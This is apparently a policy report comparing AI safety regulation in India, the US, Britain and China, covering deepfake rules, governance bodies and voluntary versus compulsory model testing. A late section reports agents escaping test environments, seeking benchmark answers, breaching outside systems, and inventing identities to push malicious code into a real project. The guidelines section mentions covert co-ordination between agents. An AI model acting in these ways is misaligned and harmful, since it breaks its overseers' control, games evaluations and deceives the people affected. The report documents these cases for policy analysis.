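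The free-speech objection is more serious. A moderator with three hours to assess an official's notice, perhaps at night and in Tamil or Assamese, has little time for legal research. According to Vikaspedia, a platform keeps its legal shield if it removes content under the rules, even with automated tools, but may lose it by leaving unlawful content up, so the safest course is to delete first. Satire and genuine footage of police violence could be removed along with the fakes, and restoring a post two days later is usually too late to reach its audience. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, had already objected to MeitY regulating AI through amendments to the IT Rules.

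Critics have recent reasons for distrust. In 2023 the government amended the same rules to let a state fact-checking unit identify false statements about the government's own business. The Bombay High Court struck down that amendment in September 2024. On 30 March 2026, weeks after the synthetic media rules took effect, MeitY proposed further changes. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) warned that these would let the government treat ordinary users who comment on the news much like registered publishers. Amnesty International (2026) said the proposal would put such users under an oversight system that includes a committee of government departments. A late addition to the package would, according to ThePrint, require AI labels to stay visible throughout a video, so a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough.

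The government replies that fakes spread in minutes and that their victims, many of them women, cannot wait a day and a half. It also notes, as safeguards, that only fairly senior officials have been able to send removal notices since November 2025 and that they must give reasons. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected a challenge by Elon Musk's company X to Sahyog, the online portal agencies use to send the notices.

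This reply is convincing for intimate images, because the person shown is usually the one complaining, the content is easy to recognise, and two hours can make a real difference. The reply is much weaker for political speech, where the official who asks for removal may work for the politician the post embarrasses. The ministry shortened the deadline for both, although it could have done so only for intimate images and left platforms more time for political speech.

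### Guidelines before law

For AI in general, the government chose a much lighter approach. In July 2025, MeitY appointed a committee to draft guidelines, which rest on seven principles, or sutras: trust; putting people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that users and regulators can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The committee adapted these from a report on AI in finance that the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, published in August.

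Most governments could accept six of these principles. The distinctive one is "Innovation over restraint", which the committee qualifies by saying that responsible innovation should take priority over caution only when "all other things" are equal. The committee does not explain how a regulator would determine whether they are equal.

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". Existing laws cover many harms. The criminal code and the Information Technology Act apply to someone who uses a deepfake to impersonate another person, and the data protection act applies to a company that trains a model on personal data without consent. Like Britain's white paper, the guidelines leave enforcement to the regulators for each field. Voluntary measures would fill the remaining gaps, and some could become compulsory as the industry matured.

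The committee did find laws that needed review or amendment. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, because some families abort girls. An AI model that reads medical scans could also reveal the sex, so the committee wanted lawmakers to review the ban with such models in mind. A larger problem concerns the law that protects intermediaries from liability. It covers companies that pass on other people's content without selecting or changing it, but a chatbot writes its own answers. The committee thought this protection probably did not cover many AI systems, and asked for an amendment to settle who is liable.

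The guidelines also cover loss of control. The committee discusses AI agents that might co-ordinate through covert protocols, and recommends monitoring standards, audit trails and human decisions at critical points. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the government's press office, lists recommendations that include compulsory human oversight in sensitive sectors and a national system for reporting AI incidents. These remain recommendations, and no Indian rule requires a developer to measure whether its model can hack a bank.

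The committee's method for ranking risks makes such a rule less likely. It wants an Indian framework based on "empirical evidence of harm". This is sensible for a country with few specialist regulators and many urgent problems, and it keeps officials from simply copying other countries' fears. But it favours harms that have already happened, such as those from deepfakes, which have had many Indian victims. There is no such evidence for a danger introduced by a new model until somebody uses the model.

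### Three bodies, mostly new

The committee proposed two new bodies and a larger role for an existing one. By December 2026 all three existed in some form.

The AI Governance Group was meant to co-ordinate policy across government. The ministry created it on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, according to MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). Vaishnaw chairs it, and its members include the government's chief scientific and economic advisers, senior civil servants and a representative of the national security staff. The word "Economic" reflects a change in the group's job. As well as studying emerging risks and gaps in the law, it must assess which jobs AI will affect and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". According to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, this part of the job responds to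 the government's Economic Survey, which recommended that the spread of AI fit the labour market. A use that is technically ready could be deferred because too many workers would lose their jobs at once. None of the other three countries has given its main AI body quite that task.

The central bank, the markets regulator and the competition authority have no seats on the group, although the guidelines rely on such regulators for enforcement. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, reports that their absence has raised questions about whether the arrangement is complete. The group's legal basis is an office memorandum rather than a statute. It can issue guidelines and co-ordinate ministries, but the memorandum gives it no power to fine a company or stop a release.

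A Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), dated the same day, tasks it with reporting on new AI abilities, possible risks and developments abroad. *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, describes its role as translating technical issues into usable advice. Its six members are the chair (the holder of Krishnan's post), two professors and representatives of three industry bodies, including the DSCI. No member comes from a consumer or civil liberties group, and none works mainly on testing frontier models.

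Vaishnaw announced the third body, the Indian AI Safety Institute, in January 2025, before the guidelines came out. It was planned as a hub that would work through universities and other partners, so it resembles China's network more than Britain's single laboratory. The guidelines assign it research, drafting standards and safety testing. The government's announced projects in this field include tools for detecting deepfakes and cloned voices, a study of gender bias in language models used in farming, and software for probing the security of AI systems. These are useful for Indian problems, but none of them tests a particular frontier model. In February 2026 the government's summary still listed "adequate resources" for the institute as something to be provided.

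### Access as a form of safety

Indian officials think a country can also suffer from having too little AI, or AI that others built for other people, so they do not see this record as neglect. In a foreword to the guidelines, Krishnan calls the concentration of computing power, data and models in a few global players a "critical challenge". A farmer who speaks only Odia gains little from a safe chatbot that works well only in English, and a clinic with no radiologist may be better off with an imperfect model than with none.

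The government funds AI development in line with this view. By August 2025 it was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates, with a target of 100,000. It was also paying up to 25% of the computing costs of four start-ups building Indian models. Its data platform, AIKosh, grew from 1,500 datasets in August 2025 to more than 9,500 by February 2026. The government plans to add AI to public digital systems that already reach hundreds of millions of people, such as the Aadhaar identity scheme, the UPI payment network and Bhashini, which translates between Indian languages.

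The committee also argues that safety requires access to data and computing power. Checking whether a hiring model treats Indian applicants fairly requires test data that represents them, and testing safeguards at the scale of India's population takes computing power. Foreign laboratories have little reason to look for caste bias. The committee thinks its approach could suit other countries of the Global South for the same reasons, and India promoted the approach at the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

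Cheap chips and local datasets help India find flaws in the models it builds and uses, but they do not protect an Indian hospital from an attacker with a stronger model built elsewhere. To guard against such attacks, India needs either early access to those models or some influence over how their developers release them, and subsidies provide neither. Officials are right that development and catastrophic risk should not compete for attention, but catastrophic risk received very little attention until 2026.

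### The turn towards a law

The government's position on legislation changed within a year of the guidelines. In late April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that officials expected the new governance group to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI in India, including the developers of language models. One official said that such companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws". Officials also wanted regulatory sandboxes and planned to concentrate funding on a few uses in health, farming and education that could show results within 12 to 18 months.

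In July Krishnan said publicly that existing laws had dealt with AI's first problems but that India might need a dedicated law as the risks evolved. Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, gives cyber threats and deepfakes as the reasons for considering a new law. On 8 October Vaishnaw said the "time has come" to regulate AI (Business Today, *‘Time has come’*, 2026) and promised a consultation paper within a month. By 23 October the minister was saying that the risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

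Vaishnaw's priorities had changed less than the choice of policy instrument. Both Business Today and IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) describe a paper centred on safety and deepfakes. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), a fuller version of the IANS report, has Vaishnaw saying of deepfakes that "people believe them" and are lured into doing wrong things. He also wanted the paper to cover skills and ensure that nobody is left behind. He said that industry would have to take the main responsibility for the risks, amid growing cyberattacks, and that legislation would have to work together with technical tools. A law on these lines might only extend the synthetic media rules. It could also require developers to test for hacking ability, but Vaishnaw did not promise that.

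The consultation paper did not appear in November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. Officials could be adding frontier risks to a paper that began with deepfakes. For now, the delay also leaves India with a two-hour deadline for morphed photographs but no deadline, test or reporting duty for models that can break into a bank's systems.

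## Which risks each country puts first

All four governments say they want AI to be safe, but they mean different things by "safe". India's priorities are nearly the reverse of those in the US, where the government tests models for hacking ability but has only one narrow federal law on faked pictures.

### One model in four systems

Suppose a company has just trained a closed model that finds software flaws better than human experts do and makes convincing video of real people speaking Hindi or Mandarin. The company wants to offer it to the public next month. For each country, assume the company is local.

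In the United States, the model's ability to find flaws would draw the government's attention. If the model crossed the secret threshold, the developer could offer it for the 30-day federal review under Executive Order 14409. The developer could also decline, but after the Fable shutdown it could not be confident that the launch would go undisturbed. Separately, California's law would require a large developer to publish a safety framework.

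Once a model is released, the White House order relies on prosecution. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The order does not address fake video. According to the Takshashila Institution, the TAKE IT DOWN Act would require platforms to remove a fake intimate video of a real person, and whoever published it could face up to two years in prison if the victim was an adult. The act would not cover a fake video of a senator confessing to bribery, so the senator would have to turn to state law or sue for defamation.

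In Britain, AISI would ask for early access, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. It would be concerned about the video ability mostly because it could be used for fraud or child abuse, which are within AISI's remit. Neither ability would legally oblige the developer to submit the model for testing, so the company could refuse and launch anyway. After release, British law would deal with particular uses, such as sharing a faked intimate image without consent or breaking into a computer, which are both crimes.

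In China the company would have to file because it was offering the model to the public, and the rules on synthetic media would also apply because the model can make video. The company would test the model's answers for forbidden content, check users' identities, and put a visible and a hidden label on every clip. The CAC could hold back the launch. A fake Mandarin speech by a senior leader is the sort of output Chinese regulators most want to prevent. The company could complete this process without anyone measuring the model's ability to find security flaws, because the filing standard has no hacking test.

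After release, Chinese social networks would check uploaded clips for labels, and the CAC could punish companies that left them out. In its review of 2025, the Takshashila Institution judged that labelling was enforced more weakly than the requirement to file recommendation algorithms, and that regulators' technical capacity to review frontier models was still weak. Enforcement of labelling became stricter in 2026.

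In India the company would not have to submit anything before release, but it would have to label its video and try to stop users from making unlawful clips. If somebody posted a fake Hindi speech by a chief minister, a large social network would have to label it and, if it received a valid official notice, remove it within three hours. The same rules would apply to a Mandarin clip. No rule would apply to the flaw-finding until somebody used it to commit a crime.

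The table answers the five comparison questions for this closed model.

| Question | UK | US | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule binding? | No, testing is by agreement | Federal review is voluntary; state transparency laws are binding | Yes | Yes, for synthetic media |
| What triggers it? | The developer's consent to a test | Hacking ability above a secret threshold | Offering the model to the public | Making or spreading realistic fakes |
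| Who tests? | AISI | Federal agencies | The developer or an assessor it hires; the CAC reviews the result | Nobody tests the model; platforms check clips |
| Can anyone stop the release? | Only the developer | The developer; the government has also used export control | The CAC | Only the developer |
| Which harm is in view? | Hacking, weapons, loss of control | Hacking | Forbidden or misleading content | Deepfakes and impersonation |

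### The same model with open weights

Now suppose that the company publishes the model's weights for anyone to download.

If the people who described the unpublished framework to Axios were right, the model would no longer be subject to the federal review in the United States, but California's transparency duties would still apply. An export-control directive like the one against Anthropic would achieve little after the model's release.

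AISI would still need the company's consent to test the model before release. After release, it could download the weights and test them without asking, but criminals could download them too.

In China, publishing a model's weights may not count as offering a service to the public, so the duty to file would probably fall on companies that built public chatbots or video tools with the model. As Sheehan and Singer point out, version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that a defect in one model can spread to every product built on it. It proposes to "strengthen" the assessment of such defects, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

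In India, users could run the model at home and leave out the labels, so identifying AI-generated clips would depend more on social networks and their imperfect detectors. The removal deadlines would work much as before because they apply to the clip, whichever tool made it.

Open weights weaken a policy centred on hacking more than one centred on fake video, because platforms can remove fake videos, but an attack on a hospital's network does not pass through a platform. Once the weights are public, the hospital's best defence is to fix its security flaws before an attacker uses the model to find them.

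### What the official lists have in common

Governments also name risks that they have not yet made rules about, and these lists overlap more than the rules do.

Hacking is the most widely shared concern. It is the only ability that Executive Order 14409 measures, and it is central to AISI's tests. Version 3.0 of China's framework describes models that hacked into external systems, and Indian officials cite cyber threats as a reason for a new law. AISI's work, American state laws and China's framework also cover biological and chemical weapons, but India has announced no test for them.

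Loss of control appears in AISI's programme, most of the American state bills on frontier models, China's framework and India's guidelines. The American order does not mention it. In China the idea appears alongside older political concerns. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, the Shanghai researcher, described the aims of version 2.0 of the framework as protecting national security, social stability and the "long-term survival of humanity". Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website.

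The governments are furthest apart on bias. Britain took it out of AISI's remit in 2025. The Takshashila Institution reports that the Trump administration has been revising NIST's risk guidance to remove references to fairness and bias. The administration has also told federal agencies to favour models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. China counts nine kinds of discrimination among the risks in its filing test. Fairness and equity is one of the seven principles in India's guidelines.

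*Astra* (2026), a risk list for India written by researchers rather than officials, begins with bias against castes, genders and speakers of particular languages. It also includes "situational awareness", meaning the risk that designers may assume fast 5G in places where connections are poor. Researchers who study loss of control use the same phrase for a model's ability to recognise its own circumstances, such as being tested. British and Indian officials could therefore agree to put "situational awareness" on a common list but plan for entirely different risks.

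The Chinese and Indian texts give more weight to jobs. Version 2.0 of China's framework warns that AI will lower the value of labour and significantly reduce demand for traditional work, whereas the first version mentioned employment only vaguely. India's new governance group has to assess which jobs AI will affect. The American order does not mention jobs, and AISI's security remit does not centre on them.

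### What happens when researchers count

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison of Chinese and American texts in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including laws, standards and company papers. They read these line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 quotations by risk and by method of governance. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people.

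Two of the researchers then graded how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled any disagreements by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant mostly different views or emphases. The countries agreed more about the risks than about how to respond to them. Of eight kinds of risk, two showed strong overlap: unreliable systems and too little openness with users. Five showed moderate overlap, including bias, poor cybersecurity and dangerous abilities such as help with weapons. Only privacy showed weak overlap.

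Two countries can also name the same danger but test for different things. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, included hazardous chemicals in its safety benchmark, but under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's order focused on how much an AI system adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with the internet. A content test checks the answer for forbidden text, while a test of added ability measures whether a novice gets closer to a weapon. A model could pass the content test by refusing blunt questions and still help someone who broke the task into harmless-looking steps.

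This study's American and Chinese material is now dated. Much of the American material came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has revoked. The Chinese frameworks with the fullest passages on weapons and loss of control came out after the researchers had collected their documents. Companies also supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, so the results for China cover Alibaba and Tencent as well as the state. The researchers did not calculate how consistently different people would sort the same passages.

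Other counts cover more documents but give less detail on these four countries. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded*, by Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, identified 314 categories of risk in EU, American and Chinese rules and the policies of 16 companies. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), which summarises that work, says that governments' different national priorities lead to different rules. A list of categories shows which risks each government or company mentions, but not whether a mention is a paragraph of advice or a test with a pass mark.

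CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* used a language model to sort more than 950 documents, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on a sample of six documents. Security flaws in AI systems were among the most covered risks, and the devaluation of human effort was among the least. But MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which draws on the same collection, warns that the documents are mostly American, federal and in English. The results cannot show whether China or India has moved closer to the United States.

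The evidence on which risks Britain puts first is even weaker. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that American, European and British texts list similar risks in different words, but the British text it uses is the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, which does not set British policy.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay from shortly before the release of Mythos, examines the gap between naming a risk and acting on it. It scores 21 laws, frameworks, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for specific provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. The essay also groups the risks into eight broad areas. Across all pairings of a document with an area, 58% had no coverage, 30% had only a mention and 2% reached the top score. These scores are one person's judgements, and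 the essay does not separate them by country, but they are a good reason to distrust any claim of agreement based on shared vocabulary.

### Do the powers agree on catastrophe?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that the two countries agree on AI's gravest dangers. It draws on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and names four that it says recur across political systems: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control.

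GCSP then argues that governments are turning to similar tools. South Korean and Chinese texts and the draft American AI bill use training computation of around 10^26 operations as a marker for the most powerful systems. Testing before release and duties to report serious incidents are both spreading, and New York's 72-hour limit for reporting is a possible model. These measures do not need a common ideology, since countries with very different politics already co-operate on aviation safety and disease surveillance, where co-operation also began with narrow, practical measures.

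Events since July have added some support. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that at the Washington summit in September, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control". The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for incidents. By November, the plans for the dialogue included sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

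The evidence of agreement is strongest on weapons. No government wants terrorists to have a new pathogen, and Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on this even in 2024. The evidence is weakest on manipulation, although GCSP includes it among "the four risks nobody disputes". The American order leaves it out, and Siddiqui and colleagues found little Chinese recognition of persuasion as a dangerous model capability. Chinese regulators have long worried about services that can mobilise the public, but their concern may extend to truthful messages that bring people onto the streets. American legislators who worry about AI manipulation probably do not want to prevent such messages.

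GCSP also treats some voluntary work as national policy. Its main Chinese example of testing for extreme risks before release is a voluntary framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia. The tests that Chinese companies must pass to launch a chatbot are about content. The American review is voluntary and covers only hacking.

Sceptics can accept that the fears are sincere but doubt that the countries fear the same things. Sheehan and Singer write that the Chinese Communist Party fears AI escaping human control, and therefore the party's control. An American official would hardly consider a model that obeyed only the party to be safely under control. Hacking raises a similar problem. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American documents expressed particular concern about improving the cyber abilities of "countries of concern", which include China. Both governments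 want to stop criminals from using a powerful hacking model, but each also has reasons to want a better model than the other's.

The United States and China have not settled on a name for the technology. ABC News reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed at the September summit to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the Chinese state agency's English announcement of the dialogue, called it "artificial intelligence".

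Rivalry also limits what the United States and China will give up to reduce a danger they both recognise. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both see AI as a means of competing. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to co-ordinate on safety.

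The invented model shows that the sceptics are right about the present rules, but governments with different aims can still use a common test. The US government might want to know whether a model can help make a pathogen because it fears terrorists, and the Chinese government because it fears disorder. Both could use the same laboratory questions. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear explosions while their weapons were aimed at each other. Different aims cause more trouble when governments have to decide how to respond to a result, especially if their own country's best model fails.

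Changes to binding rules would do more to settle the argument than further declarations about human control, which both sides expect. If China added hacking or pathogen tasks to its filing standard, with a pass mark, it would be treating catastrophic risk as seriously as forbidden content. If the United States extended its review to biological abilities and open-weight models, its list would look more like Britain's. India's delayed consultation paper could provide an earlier sign, depending on whether it proposes tests for dangerous abilities or only longer-lasting labels. Applying Siddiqui and colleagues' method to documents from 2026, and grading binding rules separately from advice, could also help.

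The strongest evidence would be a decision that went against a government's own interests. Beijing might hold back a popular Chinese open-weight model because it could help someone make a pathogen, or Washington might delay an American model whose dangers fell mainly on other countries. The action against Fable cost a leading American company 19 days of sales, but it doesn't qualify, because the official who explained it to Axios said its purpose was to protect America's own national security systems.

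## Whether voluntary testing is enough

No national law in any of the four countries requires a developer to let outsiders measure a model's hacking ability before the public can use it. In Britain and the United States, such testing depends on the developer's consent.

### The case for asking

In May 2026 the White House was reportedly considering compulsory review of new models, similar to drug approval. Lyons (2026) argued against this in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Trials can estimate a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of inputs, and nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail. Developers with full access to their own models still cannot stop them from making things up, so an official certificate of safety would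 give false comfort. Lyons adds that large companies can afford approval more easily than start-ups, which may explain why some of them ask for licensing.

Lyons would rely on companies' concern for their reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. Court cases would show which abilities and design choices injure people, and the industry could base its standards on those cases. The main example is Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The company discovered the model's hacking ability in its own tests, restricted the release and gave defenders access, all without a legal order.

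Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, worries more about losing access to foreign models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave AISI their recent core models before release, eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports. Narayan did not rule out a law.

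A company may also be more willing to give an unreleased model to scientists who cannot fine it. AISI can replace a test as soon as models outgrow it, while a statute would have to define what developers must submit. For example, according to eWEEK, a law would have to specify whether the test covers only the model or also the tools, passwords and network access that turn it into an agent.

### The case for requiring

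The Commons committee that listed ten gaps in Britain's framework objects that voluntary co-operation does not guarantee access or action. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) similarly argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access depends on the developers' goodwill, which is "no longer certain".

Commercial pressure is another reason for a law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several developers measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one company lowers its standards, the next can argue that its model adds little danger, and standards can fall across the industry without any company openly abandoning a promise.

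Lyons is right that a test cannot prove a model safe. AISI acknowledges that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But a test can show that a model is dangerous, and a hospital's security team would benefit from knowing that before release. This uncertainty also weakens the case for letting companies police themselves, because their own tests are equally incomplete.

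The Mythos example is less reassuring than Lyons suggests. Anthropic was cautious in April, but in June it released Fable 5, which the government thought it should have delayed. Self-policing provides no way to settle such a disagreement.

### Did companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the Biden administration's 2023 commitments. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

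The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. They did best on labelling synthetic images and sound, where the average was 92%, but companies that made no such models received full marks, and the eight that made them averaged 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing safety information with government, because they had signed testing agreements with the American institute that later became CAISI.

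A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would score zero on security. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish the evidence the scores rely on. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since a company might have tested its models anyway.

Stelling and colleagues, from the safety organisation SaferAI, studied the safety frameworks that 12 developers published after the 2024 Seoul summit. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. Every company scored below 25% on defining such limits. The median overall score was 18%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every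 criterion would have scored 54%.

The table compares the eight companies that appear in both studies.

| Company | White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | Seoul frameworks, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google (DeepMind for Seoul) | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
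| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The scores in the two columns differ so much mainly because the researchers used different criteria. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for adequate public evidence that a company had done something. Stelling and colleagues compared the wording of each framework with practice in much older industries, and marked down phrases such as "may consider". A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises.

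Judgement also affects the rankings. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it assessed more than the written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

Some Seoul signatories never published a framework, a failure that is clear without a score. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories had not fully kept their promises, including Meta and xAI, which did publish frameworks.

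xAI's case shows how a voluntary limit can disappear. Its draft framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds, and the final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although it had committed to sharing such results.

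Outside reviewers with access to company records could learn much more than researchers who read public documents. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a reviewer could grade each promise as written, but vague promises would leave the grade open to interpretation. The company could instead turn its promises into specific controls before the review. A promise to protect model weights might become a list of the staff allowed to copy them and a monthly check of the access log. If reviewers found that companies kept such promises even when this delayed a profitable launch, the case for legal duties would be much weaker.

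### What government testers were given

The tests have been useful. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing an annual report by AISI's parent department, write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Developers can act quickly on such findings. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI reported fixing both within one business day.

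A count of "dozens" of vulnerabilities does not show how serious they were or how many the developers fixed. AISI and CAISI now keep most of their findings private, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether testers had enough time with a model or whether the developer changed anything in response to their findings. For each major model, AISI could publish the date it got access, how many days it had, and what the developer changed, while keeping the dangerous details secret. This record would be much better evidence for the voluntary system than a count of vulnerabilities.

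Access became less reliable in September 2026. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access, the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organisations did get access.

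On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American authorities had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days.

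These cases show that AISI can lose access for reasons unrelated to a model's safety, but they are weaker evidence for a British law than they first appear. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a British rule about models sold in Britain would not have applied to it. Such a rule could have covered Opus 5.5, but Anthropic would have had to delay the model's British launch or ignore a request from the White House. British customers might have waited 17 days for the model, a small version of the loss that Reynolds fears.

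### When agents left their test environments

In the summer of 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents had broken out of tests and into real systems. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. eWEEK writes that the models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and were looking for solutions to the benchmark being used to test them. On 6 August Meta disclosed that a model had exploited a weakness in an outside service after the security firm Irregular set up a test incorrectly. Anthropic admitted that its agents had breached other organisations.

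AISI's *Incident Report* describes an incident in AISI's own testing. According to eWEEK, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

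AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. These conditions were unusual, so the incident rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave.

AISI declared an incident, stopped the tests and published a 35-page technical report, although Britain has no mandatory reporting system for such incidents. Voluntary reporting can therefore produce detailed and embarrassing accounts. But the public learns only about incidents that somebody notices and chooses to disclose, sometimes months late, as with the Medicare intrusion in Australia. Nobody can tell from five or six honest reports how many other incidents remain secret. An inspector could check for these by comparing companies' internal logs with their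 public statements. If nothing serious was missing from the statements, a legal duty to report would be much less urgent.

AISI's incident also complicates the case for compulsory testing. If a law required tests like these for every frontier model, powerful models would run with their safeguards off more often. The law would therefore need containment rules for government testers as well as companies.

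The Trump administration had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety rules. But on 9 October its new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The government would still need a legal power to penalise companies that fail to report them.

### What binding rules have produced

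China has the most experience with compulsory tests before launch. The CAC announced that 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The figure is now old and does not cover how many companies gave up or how long the others waited, but it shows that a regulator can process hundreds of services without halting an industry.

It also reveals nothing about frontier risks, because the filing standard does not test for them. Chinese developers have voluntarily published little about them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, none of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework by November 2025. Stelling and colleagues report that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a safety framework.

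American developers disclosed more about weapons and hacking under voluntary promises than Chinese developers did under binding rules. The Chinese rules were written for a different purpose, so this does not show that voluntary systems work better. It suggests that a binding rule gets companies to do what it specifies and little else. If China added a hacking test with a pass mark and then blocked the launch of a popular service that failed it, that would be far better evidence of what a legal duty can achieve.

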